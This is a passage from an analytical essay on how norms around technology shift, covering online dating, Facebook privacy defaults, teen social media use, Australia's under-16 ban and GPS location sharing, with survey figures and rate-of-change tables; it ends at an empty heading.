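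Approval of online dating can keep growing after use levels off. People who were already married when dating sites appeared may come to approve of them but have no reason to join one. In the January 2026 SSRS survey, about half of adults under 50 had used online dating, compared with 20% of those 50 and over.

But fewer adults came to see online dating as safe. In October 2019, 53% of adults told Pew that dating sites and apps were a safe way to meet people. Pew Research Center's *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field* puts the share at 48% in July 2022. SSRS asked a slightly different question, about meeting someone in person after finding them on a site, and the share who called this safe fell from 61% in January 2024 to 57% in January 2026. *Romantic Recession* (Cox and Hammond, 2025), an American Survey Center report, shows a much steeper fall, from 53% in 2019 to 41% in 2024.

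The two results for 2024 are 20 points apart, so these surveys do not show a single trend. But Pew and SSRS each found a decline of around two points a year when they repeated their own questions.

| Measure | Period | Change in share | Points per year | Yearly change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New heterosexual couples who met online | 1995–2017 | 2% to 39% | +1.7 | +17% |
| New heterosexual couples who met through friends | 1995–2017 | 33% to 20% | −0.6 | −3% |
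| "A good way to meet people", internet users | 2005–2015 | 44% to 62% | +1.9 | +8% |
| "Desperate", internet users | 2005–2015 | 29% to 19% | −1.0 | −6% |
| Safe, all adults (Pew) | 2019–2022 | 53% to 48% | −1.8 | −7% |
| Safe, all adults (SSRS) | 2024–2026 | 61% to 57% | −2.0 | −8% |

Online dating and approval of it grew at similar speeds in percentage points, but in odds, online dating grew about twice as fast because it started from almost nothing. The perceived safety of online dating has since fallen about as fast as approval rose, but the fall has lasted much less time, and the change in the SSRS figures only just exceeds the margin of error.

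People do not seem to have gone back to looking down on online daters, though Pew did not ask in its later surveys whether they were desperate. In 2019, 54% of adults told Pew that relationships that begin online are just as successful as others. SSRS found 61% in 2024 and 58% in 2026, a difference within the margin of error. Also in 2019, 22% told Pew that online dating had had a mostly positive overall effect on dating and relationships, and 26% said mostly negative. By 2022 both shares had fallen, to 18% and 21%, while the share who saw neither effect had grown from 50% to 59%, which looks more like indifference than hostility.

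People can distrust online dating without stigmatising those who use it. Someone may think a site is unsafe because of whom they might meet there, yet think no less of a friend who has joined. In 2015 only 23% of adults called online daters desperate, but 58% thought that online dating was more dangerous than other ways of meeting people.

Many users have good reason to be wary. Among women aged 18 to 34 who had used dating sites or apps, 57% told Pew in 2019 that someone had sent them an unsolicited sexually explicit message or image, and 19% that someone had threatened to physically harm them. In Cox and Hammond's report, the share of never-married women who considered dating apps safe fell from 58% to 35% in five years. In Pew's surveys, however, users' views of safety did not change between 2019 and 2022, and the decline came from people who had never used the apps. They may have been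 reacting to stories they had heard. In Cox and Hammond's report, 41% of single women said they often see social media posts by women describing bad dates.

The loss of introductions through friends may itself have made trust harder to build. A man who behaves badly towards a friend's friend is likely to hear about it from the friend, but a stranger from an app can disappear. Daters also seem to feel less obliged to strangers. In Cox and Hammond's survey, only 14% of single people said they would probably or definitely agree to a second date after a bad first one with someone they had met online, compared with 45% if a close friend had introduced them. The shift to meeting online may therefore have removed some of the informal sanctions that had kept people polite.

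### How much of this did the internet cause?

Families began losing their role as matchmakers half a century before the first popular web browsers appeared, so the internet cannot have started the trend. According to the Institute for Family Studies, friends overtook family as the most common way for couples to meet in 1943. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that meeting through family, church, neighbours and school had all been declining since 1940. They attribute the family's shrinking role to later marriage and to young adults living independently of their parents.

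From the Second World War until about 2013, couples most often met through friends. The share who did so fell sharply only once meeting online had become a serious alternative. Online meeting grew in two bursts, one after web browsers arrived and the other after smartphones did. Given this timing, the technology probably drew couples away from introductions by friends, although the timing doesn't rule out that friends were becoming less willing or able to make them.

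The earlier decline in parents' influence probably made the rise of online dating easier, since parents who no longer chose or vetted their children's partners were in a weaker position to object to a stranger from a website. Technology for bypassing friends and family already existed. Anderson and colleagues trace personal advertisements back to around 1700, and video dating services existed decades before Tinder, but neither displaced friends as a way to meet partners. Dating sites offered far more choice for little effort, and their users were already used to choosing for themselves.

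The landline telephone would have been a poor guide to this outcome. Research had found that people mostly used it to talk to those they already knew, so Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether online dating would likewise reinforce the role of friends and family. They found instead that nine out of ten couples who met online had been strangers.

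## Social media and what people share about themselves and others

People on dating sites write profiles for strangers. Users of Facebook and other social networks describe themselves to a mix of friends, acquaintances and strangers. The company running the network chooses the *default settings*, which determine who can see a profile unless its owner changes them. When profiles become more open, people may have changed their minds about privacy, or the company may have changed a default.

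Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the first explanation on 8 January 2010, at an awards ceremony in San Francisco. He said that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people, and that "that social norm is just something that's evolved over time" (Prince, 2010, *Facebook CEO*). He said Facebook's job was to keep its system in line with current norms. A month earlier, the company had introduced new privacy controls. Many users thought the recommended settings would make them share more than they wanted, and several campaign groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

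### What one campus showed to strangers

In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network, most of them undergraduates at the start. Seven times between November 2005 and May 2011, they recorded what each profile showed to an account that belonged to the network but had no friends on it. "Public" in their study therefore means visible to any stranger in the university network. They tracked twelve items of information, including the six below.

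| Share of panel showing it publicly | Nov 2005 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdate | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Home town | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

By October 2009, three months before Zuckerberg spoke, people in the panel were showing strangers far less than they had in 2005. The share with a public birthdate had fallen by 16.5 points a year, and the odds of making it public had more than halved each year. No opinion about phones or online dating changed as fast for as long.

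The researchers followed the same people throughout, so neither new users joining nor younger cohorts replacing older ones can explain the fall. Graduation doesn't explain it either, because over 98% of the panel still belonged to the university network in 2011. But the students did get older. Someone who was 20 in 2005 was probably looking for work by 2009, and the network included alumni and staff who might hire them or write them a reference.

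Their audience also grew. The number of profiles found on the network rose from 6,380 in 2005 to about 15,000 in 2009, and from 2006 Facebook gradually opened to people outside universities. A student could have believed all along that strangers should not know her birthdate, but hidden it only once Facebook stopped feeling like a student directory. Her behaviour would then have changed without any change in the norm. Facebook also gave users finer privacy controls over these years, which made hiding things easier. The fall is therefore weak evidence that people came to value privacy more, but good evidence that they were not becoming more open with strangers.

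### How the default reversed the trend

Between October 2009 and November 2010, public disclosure rose for nine of the twelve items. Stutzman and colleagues identify seven of these increases as significant: high school, home town, address, interests, and favourite music, books and films. They attribute these seven increases to two changes Facebook made during that period.

In December 2009 Facebook introduced new privacy controls and reclassified some information as public. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had not adequately told users that the changes would override their earlier choices. In April 2010 Facebook began turning profile entries such as home towns, schools and favourite bands into links to shared pages, and made the links public by default. The screen that introduced the change had buttons for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later", and an option in smaller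 type to choose pages individually, but no button for refusing.

In both 2005 and 2009, almost the same share of the panel showed their birthdate as showed their high school. Facebook then turned schools into links but left birthdates alone. Over the next thirteen months, the share showing their school rose by 17 points, while the share showing their birthdate fell by eight. If people had generally become more relaxed about strangers, both should have risen.

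A birthdate is arguably more sensitive than the name of a school, but public disclosure of home towns more than doubled even though they are sensitive too. Two of the researchers had shown earlier that a home town and a birthdate together can be used to guess someone's social security number.

Users had about a year to hide these items again and mostly did not, which a defender of Zuckerberg could also cite in his favor. But leaving a default alone is weak evidence of approval. Some users may not have minded the change, while others may not have noticed it or known how to reverse it.

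A default can still help create a norm. Once most classmates' home towns are visible, people come to expect it, and someone who hides theirs may start to look secretive. That would create the empirical expectation in Bicchieri's definition, and perhaps later the normative one. Duck of Minerva's politics blog post *We Decided That These Would Be the Social Norms Now* (2010) takes its title from another line in the same interview. As an explanation of why profiles became more open in 2010, that line fits the Carnegie Mellon data better than the one about norms evolving.

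### More for friends, and for companies

Zuckerberg's claim is more plausible if it is about sharing with friends. Stutzman and colleagues argue that users told their friends more and more over the same years. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers used an account with no friends and could not see what people shared privately. The number of items a profile could contain more than tripled between 2005 and 2012. Facebook added status updates in 2006, which invited people to post every day. A 2010 survey found that 15% of American adult users updated their status on an average day. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount its average user shared was doubling every year.

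What users shared with friends also reached Facebook, app makers and, indirectly, advertisers, companies the researchers call "silent listeners". They cite an analysis of more than 9,000 popular apps that counted 138 million permission requests for users' birthdays. Many people who had hidden their birthdate from strangers may have passed it to a company they had never heard of. In another study the researchers cite, social media users also underestimated how many people saw their posts, guessing about a quarter of the true number.

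All of this is consistent with people keeping the same norm between 2005 and 2011, which was to share personal information with friends but not with strangers. They may have followed it more carefully as the number of strangers grew, while unknowingly giving companies more information.

National surveys also suggest that users were managing their profiles more actively. Pew Research Center found that 63% of people with a social media profile had removed someone from their friends list by 2011, up from 56% in 2009. Over the same period, the share who had deleted other people's comments from their profile rose from 36% to 44%, and the share who had removed their name from a photo rose from 30% to 37%.

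These increases of about four points a year are weaker evidence than they look. The figures include everyone who had *ever* done these things, and that share tends to rise the longer people own an account. Photo tagging had also become more automated, so people had more tags to remove. The privacy settings are better evidence. In 2011, 58% of users kept their main profile visible only to friends, and 20% left it completely public. Keeping it private took some effort, since 48% reported at least some difficulty with the controls.

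### Photographing other people

Privacy settings protect only what users post themselves. Anyone with a phone can photograph a stranger and publish the picture, and no setting lets the stranger prevent it.

Most Americans still object to taking a photo or video of someone without asking permission. In a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 46% of adults said this is never acceptable and 27% said it is rarely acceptable, for a combined 74% (the figures are rounded). Of the eight public behaviours in the survey, only smoking around other people drew more disapproval. Pew's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder* reports that 78% of women and 69% of men disapprove of taking such photos, and that older adults object more than younger ones.

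Pew has asked this only once, so nobody can calculate a rate of change from it, but we can set an upper limit on how fast disapproval has fallen. If every American adult had disapproved when the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, disapproval would have fallen by 26 points in a little over 17 years, or 1.5 points a year. Any real decline since then must have been slower on average, and disapproval may have risen. Most people don't think they may film whomever they like, even though nearly everyone now carries a camera.

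But the question covers many different acts. Respondents may have imagined a stranger filming them on a train or a friend taking a picture at a party, and their answers may depend on whether the picture ends up online. Parents post pictures of children too young to be asked. Xinhua's *Parents back Australia's under-16 social media ban despite daily use* (2026) describes a survey of 726 parents of children aged up to eight in Western Australia. Despite concerns about their children's privacy, 67% had posted photos of them online. Parents usually give permission on a small child's behalf, so they may not feel they are breaking any rule.

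### Teenagers on themselves and on one another

Opinion about children's use of social media has recently changed much faster. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025) reports that 48% of Americans aged 13 to 17 thought in autumn 2024 that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32% in 2022, or about seven points a year. The share who saw a mostly positive effect fell from 24% to 11%.

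Teenagers were much less negative about social media's effect on them personally. Only 14% thought it was mostly negative, up from 9%, and twice as many thought it was mostly positive. They may be underestimating the harm to themselves or overestimating the harm to others. Dawes's Oregon landlords made a similar mistake when they thought other landlords were stricter than they were. Since views about peers changed by 16 points and reports of personal harm by only five, the public debate may have influenced teenagers more than their own experience did.

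A year later, Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026), in *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, asked about each platform separately. Among teenagers who used TikTok, 9% said it hurt their mental health, 19% said it helped and 71% said neither. As with phones in school, adults disapproved more than young people did. About a quarter of parents thought social media hurt their teenager's mental health, and 8% thought it helped. Parents were also more likely than teenagers to think the teenager spent too much time on TikTok (44% to 28%).

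### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to enforce a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts.

Most Australians supported banning under-16s from social media before parliament passed the ban. YouGov's *Support for under-16 social media ban soars to 77% among Australians* reports that support rose from 61% in August 2024, before the government announced its plan, to 77% in November. Some of that 16-point rise may come from how the pollsters asked the question. In November, the other 23% all opposed the ban, with nobody undecided. If the August poll let people say they were unsure, that alone would have lowered its figure for support. The announcement may also have won people over, especially as both main parties backed the bill.

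A year later, as the law took effect, Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* reported 79% support in a survey of 1,598 adults by another polling firm. Later polls can't show whether living with the law changed adults' minds. The Western Australian survey found 88% support in 2026, but only among parents of young children. YouGov asked adults how to improve the law. 62% thought more parental involvement would make it more effective, and 56% thought stricter enforcement and age checks would.

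Children's behaviour hardly changed at first under Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's internet regulator, compares surveys from just before the law took effect with surveys from March and April 2026. The regulator is following more than 4,000 children, each with a parent or carer, for over two years. According to Reuters' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026), children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March as before the ban, and their parents knew less about what they did online. Pandey's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (2026) describes a smaller study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of those under 16 still used social media. CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026)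 reports growing use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, though the data come from families who had installed a parental-control app.

The regulator mainly blames the platforms for failing to check ages effectively, so the remaining accounts may reflect the companies' conduct more than what children think they ought to do. The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, which may indicate a change in expectations. If children come to believe that fewer of their friends are online, or that fewer ought to be, the pressure to join them will weaken. But a drop over a few months could also reflect the publicity around the law. Dudley-Nicholson, in *More young people like social media ban than oppose it*, reports that more than half of the children affected by the law opposed it in a survey three months after it began.

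Opinion has moved in the same direction in countries without such a law. In November 2024, DW's *Most in Germany want Australia-style social media ban* (2024) reported that support in Germany was also 77%. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) found 56% of American adults in favour, 21% opposed and 23% unsure. Excluding unsure respondents, as the Australian poll apparently did, would raise American support to 73%.

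Pew Research Center (2026) also repeated three questions from 2023 about milder rules for social media companies. Support for parental consent rose from 81% to 85% while opposition stayed at 7%, and the share who were unsure fell by the same four points. Support for age checks rose by seven points while opposition fell by only one. These shifts seem to have come more from unsure Americans forming an opinion than from opponents changing theirs.

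### Users, firms and legislators

| Measure | Period | Change in share | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdate public, Carnegie Mellon panel | 2005–2009 | 86% to 22% | −16.5 |
| Home town public, Carnegie Mellon panel | 2009–2010 | 14% to 33% | +18 |
| Teenagers who think social media mostly harm their peers | 2022–2024 | 32% to 48% | about +7 |
| US adults for limits on minors' time | 2023–2026 | 69% to 78% | +3.4 |
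| US adults for age checks | 2023–2026 | 71% to 78% | +2.6 |
| US adults for parental consent | 2023–2026 | 81% to 85% | +1.5 |

People's behaviour on Facebook changed faster than their opinions of social media, whether users or the company caused the change. Users took four years to hide their birthdates, each deciding individually. Facebook made home towns public again within thirteen months, and possibly within weeks, since the researchers took no snapshot in between. A firm can change what millions of people do before they form an opinion about it, so behaviour on a platform just after a redesign is a poor measure of a norm.

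Legislators have had less effect on behaviour so far, though they may have shifted opinion by proposing the ban. Reuters quotes an Australian minister, Andrew Leigh, calling it "an important game changer in the conversation among parents" and comparing it to minimum drinking ages, which people also break. Experts cited by Pandey want to judge the law over years, because it is meant to shape the habits of children who have not yet started using social media. Everyone who was between 10 and 15 when the law took effect will be at least 16 by December 2031, so cohort replacement could produce a new norm among under-16s within six years even if no current user gives up an account. That would require platforms to keep younger children out, and the government plans to double the maximum penalty for those that fail.

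## GPS and the expectation of being locatable

A phone works out its position by comparing signals from several Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. It does not have to transmit anything to do this, so a driver can follow a map without anyone else knowing where the car is. To show friends where its owner is, the phone must also send its position to a company's server. GPS has changed how people find their way, and sharing GPS positions has changed whether they expect to know where other people are.

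### Finding the way

There are good figures on how many people navigate by phone, but very little evidence on the norms involved. The adoption figures below come from Pew surveys reported in *New Statistics* (infoDOCKET, 2011), *Few smartphone owners check in with geosocial services* (MarketingProfs) and *Location-Based Services* (Zickuhr, 2013). "Checking in" means announcing on an app such as Foursquare that you have arrived at a place.

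| Share who use a phone to | May 2011 | February 2012 | May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get directions or local information, all adults | 23% | 41% | 45% |
| Get directions or local information, smartphone owners | 55% | about 74% | 74% |
| Check in or share location with friends, all adults | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Check in or share location with friends, smartphone owners | 12% | 18% | 12% |

The share of adults who got directions or local information by phone grew by 11 points a year. Most of that growth came in the first nine months, when Pew also reworded the question slightly. After that, the share of smartphone owners who did this stayed flat, and the share of all adults rose only because more people bought smartphones. The question also covered tips about nearby restaurants and left out the dashboard navigation devices many drivers had.

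Following a map on a phone is hardly a social norm by Bicchieri's definition, because people do it to avoid getting lost, whatever others do. Some norms around it have probably changed. Hosts used to explain the route to their guests and now send an address. A guest who turns up an hour late has a harder time blaming a wrong turn, and a stranger might find it odd if someone holding a phone asks the way to the station. Pew counted users but did not ask what anyone thought of people who get lost or ask for directions. People may ask less now because they no longer need to, not because others have come to disapprove.

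### From checking in to staying visible

Checking in rose and then fell. New smartphone owners may have been less keen on it, but that can't explain the whole fall, because the share of all adults who checked in also dropped, from 10% to 7%. Over roughly the same period, the share of social media users who attached their location to posts rose from 14% to 30%. That increase is uncertain because Pew Research Center asked in 2011 whether people ever did this, and in 2013 whether any of their accounts was currently set up to do it. Still, people seem to have been moving from announcing each visit to turning on a setting once.

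In 2012, 35% of adults who used phone apps had turned off location tracking at some point. Among teenagers who used apps, 46% had done so because they worried about other people or companies seeing the information. A forecaster in 2013 could have concluded that Americans were losing interest in sharing their location.

Location sharing has since become common. The polling firm CivicScience found that 41% of American adults share their location with at least one person, including 65% of those aged 18 to 29 and 24% of those aged 55 and over. The 41% is not comparable with the 7% from 2013, because checking in at a café is different from letting a spouse follow one's phone on a map all day. No pollster has asked Americans about location sharing in the same words throughout this period, so there is no reliable yearly growth rate.

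EMARKETER's *Location sharing now a social norm* bases its headline on the 41% figure, which is less than a majority and measures adoption, not what people expect of one another.

Companies with something to sell tend to report higher figures. All About Cookies' *Location Sharing Survey*, from a commercial website, found that 62% of Americans share their location, 21 points more than CivicScience found. Gabb, which sells phones for children, reports in *How smartphones affect relationships* that 85% of parents track their child by GPS or location sharing, far more than any independent poll of parents has found. A maker of tracking apps benefits if parents believe that all other parents already track their children.

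Commercial interests can also make tracking look more sinister. *Gen Z's latest tech craze is tracking each other's exact whereabouts* (Taylor, 2023) cites a survey by ExpressVPN, a seller of privacy software, in which as many as one in four people regularly tracked a former partner.

### Parents and their children

Parents wanted to know where their children were long before they had GPS. In 2009, about half of the parents of teenagers with mobile phones told Pew that they used the phone to monitor the child's location in some way, which could mean calling to ask. Parents expected much less contact once a child left home. In NPR's *Most parents track their 18-25-year-old kids on their smartphones* (2026), the psychologist Laurence Steinberg recalls that students in the 1980s queued for a dormitory pay phone to make a short weekly call home.

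Pew Research Center (2016) asked about monitoring tools on a teenager's phone. Pew Research Center (2020) asked parents of younger children about GPS apps or software, and Pew's *Parents' relationship with their young adult children* (2024) asked parents of young adults. The most recent figure comes from *Safety or Surveillance* (2026), a Mott Poll survey for a University of Michigan children's hospital.

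| Year of survey | Age of child | Parents who track the child's location |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 13–17 | 16% |
| 2020 | 5–8 | 25% |
| 2020 | 9–11 | 41% |
| 2023 | 18–24 | 42% |
| 2023 | 25–29 | 21% |
| 2023 | Early 30s | 9% |
| 2026 | 18–25 | 52% |

Hardly any two rows of the table are comparable, though together they suggest a large rise. *Parenting in the Digital Age* (2014), a report by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), found that 31% of parents used GPS apps to see where their children were, almost double Pew's 16% from about the same time. Differences in wording and sampling alone can therefore shift the result by 15 points.

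The two most comparable figures are 42% in 2023 and 52% in 2026, which would give a rise of about four points a year. However, the Mott Poll recruited only parents with a child aged 13 to 25 living in their household, while Pew included parents whose children had all left home. Parents may be more likely to track a child who lives with them, so the true rise could be much smaller.

Mott Poll also found that 65% of parents who did not track their adult child thought tracking felt like an invasion of the child's privacy, compared with 16% of parents who did track. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 40% of all parents, although half of all parents track. The two groups may differ because parents who object don't start tracking, or because those who start come to see it as harmless.

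Almost all the parents who tracked an adult child (96%) said the child knew, but only 54% had offered the child the option of not being tracked. The young people may not mind much. In Pew Research Center's *Parents, Young Adult Children and the Transition to Adulthood*, only 9% of adults aged 18 to 34 thought their parents were too involved in their daily lives, although many of them were not being tracked. Tracking is also often mutual. In the Mott Poll, 48% of parents said their adult child tracked them, and nine out of ten of those parents also tracked the child.

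### Who shares, and why

*How location sharing apps change the ways we communicate* (University of Illinois) describes a survey of people in the United States and Britain, who shared their location with 3.86 people on average. The number ranged from 1 to 83, and a single respondent sharing with 83 people would raise the average by about 0.4. Most of the 203 respondents shared with only one or two people, most often a romantic partner (Petrova, 2026, *The psychology of why people share their smartphone location data*).

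The researchers grouped the reasons into safety, practicality, casual use and maintaining a relationship. People wanted to know that a parent was all right or when to start cooking dinner, and some had forgotten that sharing was on. These three reasons don't depend on what other people expect, which means that much of this sharing is a habit or a convenience rather than compliance with a norm. Only a few respondents mentioned pressure from a partner or an expectation that roommates know each other's whereabouts.

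But the survey included only people who were already sharing their location. It left out people who had refused, who are the most likely to know whether refusing carries a penalty, such as having to explain it to a suspicious boyfriend.

### "Stalkers" and second phones

*Intimate surveillance of the ordinary* is the best source on the rules for location sharing. Dereymaeker, De Leyn and colleagues held 21 focus groups with 147 Belgians aged 13 to 16 in early 2025. Most of the teenagers used location tracking and called it no big deal, but they accepted it only if access was limited to close and trusted people, nobody checked all the time, and the map confirmed what the other person already knew, such as that a friend was at school.

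The teenagers enforced these rules on one another. They jokingly called people who checked too often "stalkers", and one girl used the word for her grandmother. Another paused her location because her best friend looked at it every 20 minutes. Friends stopped sharing their locations with each other during arguments, and expected a close friend to understand what this meant. These sanctions are mild, but they are good evidence of a social norm because they punish people for how they use access they have been given. One boy objected that his friends had chosen to share their location, so he could do what he liked with it, but he still called himself "kind of a stalker".

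The teenagers had less power with their parents. Many felt that a parent was entitled to insist on tracking, so instead of refusing, they found workarounds that made them look compliant on the map. Some left their phone at a friend's house before going somewhere else, some carried two phones, and others cut the internet connection so that the map kept showing their last position.

Their views on romantic partners come closest to an expectation that people *should* be locatable. Many argued that a partner with nothing to hide would have no reason to object to tracking. If refusing suggests guilt, sharing is no longer a free choice. The apps also strengthen the older duty to answer one's phone, because friends can see when someone was last online and how much battery they have left, so people can't falsely claim that their phone was dead.

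These focus groups cannot show how common any of this is or how fast it developed. The teenagers spoke in front of classmates, which may have made them sound more relaxed about tracking than they were. Dereymaeker and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Boele and colleagues in which one in four young people found any parental access to their location unacceptable, and only 10% thought it acceptable for parents to check several times a day.

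### What the courts thought people expected

American judges have also had to decide what people expect. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Since the 1960s, courts have held that the police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the police had followed a car with the help of a radio beeper, and the Supreme Court ruled that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements.

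Police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car without a valid warrant and recorded its movements for 28 days. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search. The majority opinion rested on the physical act of attaching the device, but five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that long-term tracking violated people's expectations of privacy.

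In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of records showing which mobile phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the police generally need a warrant for such records. The government argued that Carpenter had voluntarily given his location to the phone company. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected this argument because carrying a phone was "indispensable to participation in modern society".

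Legal protection of people's movements grew while location sharing was spreading, but that does not mean people had come to value privacy more. Their expectation of privacy may have stayed the same while technology made it easier to violate. Police with a beeper still had to follow the car, whereas phone records let them reconstruct months of someone's movements from a desk. Roberts reasoned that people had never expected such surveillance because it used to be too difficult and expensive.

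Court rulings are a poor measure of how fast norms change, because judges must wait for a suitable case. *Knotts* and *Jones* were 29 years apart. Rulings may also be a poor measure of public opinion. In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito warned that judges may confuse their own expectations with the public's, and that new technology can leave "popular expectations" in flux. He also noted that the test is partly circular. If the police tracked everyone, people would come to expect it, and the law would have less to protect.

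The rulings concern the police, who may use what they learn to put someone in prison. A woman can let her sister see her location at all times and still be outraged if a detective looks it up without a warrant. In 2013, 54% of internet users told Pew it was very important that only they and people they had authorised could see their location. Someone who shares their location with several friends can still hold that view.

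### Will the young keep sharing?

The 41-point gap in location sharing between adults under 30 and those 55 and over could mean that the practice will keep spreading as today's young people age. If each generation kept its present habits for life, the proportion of adults who share their location would rise by roughly 0.9 points a year as younger people replaced older ones. Brian Ogolsky, who led the Illinois study, thinks that being watched by technology companies since birth has given younger people a fundamentally different idea of what should be private.

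Stage of life could explain much of the same gap. Young adults are more likely to go out late, live with roommates and have parents who worry about them. One 24-year-old told Taylor that she had shared her location with lots of people at college, then removed all but five or six. Parental tracking drops from 42% among 18- to 24-year-olds to 9% among people in their early thirties, which fits this explanation. But it also fits a generational one, because people in their early thirties in 2023 had mostly grown up before their parents could track them.

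The teenagers in Pew's 2014–15 surveys were about 21 to 27 years old when Pew asked parents again in 2023. By then, between 21% and 42% of parents tracked children of about that age, compared with 16% when this generation were teenagers. The comparison is limited evidence, because Pew's questions differed and the later one counted even rare tracking. Still, if tracking depended only on a child's age, the share should have fallen. Parents seem to have taken up tracking as the tools became familiar and easy to use, even though their children were becoming more independent.

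Generation alone does not explain location sharing well among people in middle age. CivicScience found that 45% of millennials and 42% of Generation X, the generation before them, shared their location, although about 15 years separate the two groups. Generation X was also the most likely to share with three or more people, probably because many have a partner, children and ageing parents to keep track of. People now in their twenties may therefore stop sharing locations with friends when they reach their thirties and start sharing them with their children in their forties.

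The age gap in approval may also be smaller than the age gap in use. Nearly seven in ten adults, including a majority in every age group, told CivicScience that it is all right for parents to track their children's location. Many older people who do not share their own location apparently do not object to the practice, and may not share because nobody wants to know where they are.

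## How the rates compare, and whether newer technologies change norms faster

The rates found for phones, online dating, social media and GPS range from zero to 18 points a year. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers measured and for how long.

| Norm or practice | Measured | Dates | Change | Points per year | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones on public transport | Approval | 2002–14 | 45% to 75% | +2.5 | Weak: "talking" became "using" |
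| Phones in restaurants | Approval | 2002–14 | 28% to 38% | +0.8 | Weak: same problem |
| Phones in cinemas | Disapproval | 2002–14 | 94% to 95% | about 0 | Weak: same problem |
| Phone calls in cars | Approval | 2000–02 | 76% to 46% | about −13 | Weak: a phone retailer's polls |
| Often hearing loud calls in public | Exposure | 2006–12 | 50% to 39% | −1.8 | Fair: same question, but not about approval |
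| All-day school phone bans | Approval | 2024–26 | 36% to 48% | +7.3 | Good, but under two years |
| Couples who met online | Practice | 1995–2017 | 2% to 39% | +1.7 | Good: different-sex couples only |
| Online dating "a good way to meet people" | Approval | 2005–15 | 44% to 62% | +1.9 | Good: internet users only |
| Online dating is safe | Belief | 2019–22 | 53% to 48% | −1.8 | Fair: two surveys |
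| Birthdate visible to strangers | Practice | 2005–09 | 86% to 22% | −16.5 | Good, but one campus |
| Home town visible to strangers | Practice | 2009–10 | 14% to 33% | +18 | Good, but Facebook changed the default |
| Social media mostly harm other teenagers | Teenagers' belief | 2022–24 | 32% to 48% | about +7 | Fair: two surveys |
| Directions or local information by phone | Adoption | 2011–13 | 23% to 45% | +11 | Fair: question reworded |
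| Parents tracking an adult child | Practice | 2023–26 | 42% to 52% | about +4 | Weak: different samples |

Every rate above 2.5 points a year was measured over less than four years, while the six changes measured over six years or longer all had rates of 2.5 points or less. Part of the reason is that support can't exceed 100%, so a fast rise can't last long. Support for all-day school bans, for example, would pass 100% in 2033 if it kept growing at its present rate. Errors also affect rates more over short periods. An error of four points adds two points a year to a rate measured over two years, but only a third of a point a year to one measured over twelve.

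The table therefore can't show that norms now change faster than they did twenty years ago. Its two newest shifts in opinion, about school bans and about social media's effects on teenagers, are among its fastest, but they are also among those tracked for the shortest time. Opinion about phone calls in cars moved even faster between 2000 and 2002, then reversed direction.

Behavior often changes before approval does. Most Americans check their phone when they are with a friend, though only about a third think doing so is acceptable. Approval also tends to stall. About a third of Americans accepted phones in restaurants in both 2000 and 2016, though nearly everyone owned one by 2016. Online dating is the clearest exception, since approval rose for eight years while the share of people who had tried it did not change.

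### How much change generations can produce

Cohort replacement has a speed limit. If adult life lasts about 60 years, then roughly one adult in sixty, or 1.7%, leaves the population each year and a young adult takes their place. The resulting change in a norm is

yearly change = 1.7% × (support among those entering − support among those leaving).

Even if everyone entering the adult population held a view and everyone leaving rejected it, generational replacement would raise support by only 1.7 percentage points a year. Real gaps between generations are smaller. If 70% of those entering and 30% of those leaving held the view, replacement would add about 0.7 points a year.

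Approval of online dating rose by 1.9 points a year, slightly above the limit for generational replacement alone. If the gap between generations was 40 points, about 1.2 of the 1.9 points came from people who changed their minds or formed a view for the first time. Support for all-day school phone bans has grown more than four times as fast as that limit, even though replacement was reducing support.

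The limit applies to the adult population but not to every row of the table. Each year's new couples are a fresh group, so the share who met online could in principle jump by any amount. A fifth of 13- to 17-year-olds also age out of their group each year, so about two-fifths of those surveyed in 2024 had been too young for the 2022 survey. Replacement alone could have produced the 16-point rise in the share of teenagers who think social media harm their peers if the newcomers were 40 points more negative than those who had left. That is a very large gap for children born a few years apart, but turnover can still change a norm among teenagers quickly even if few of them change their minds.

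Slower changes are easy to mistake for people changing their minds when a new generation has replaced an older one in the age group. Wilke and Saad (2013), in *Older Americans' Moral Attitudes Changing*, reported for the polling firm Gallup that older Americans' views on matters such as premarital sex had changed significantly. *What Is Changing?* (2013), a post on the demographics blog Demo Memo, replied that the people in the age group had changed, not their views. It reported that the share of 55- to 64-year-olds who called premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 37% in 1991 to 51% in 2012. By then the people who had been 55 to 64 in 1991 were at least 76, and baby boomers, whose own views had barely changed in two decades, had taken their place.

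### How often adults change their minds

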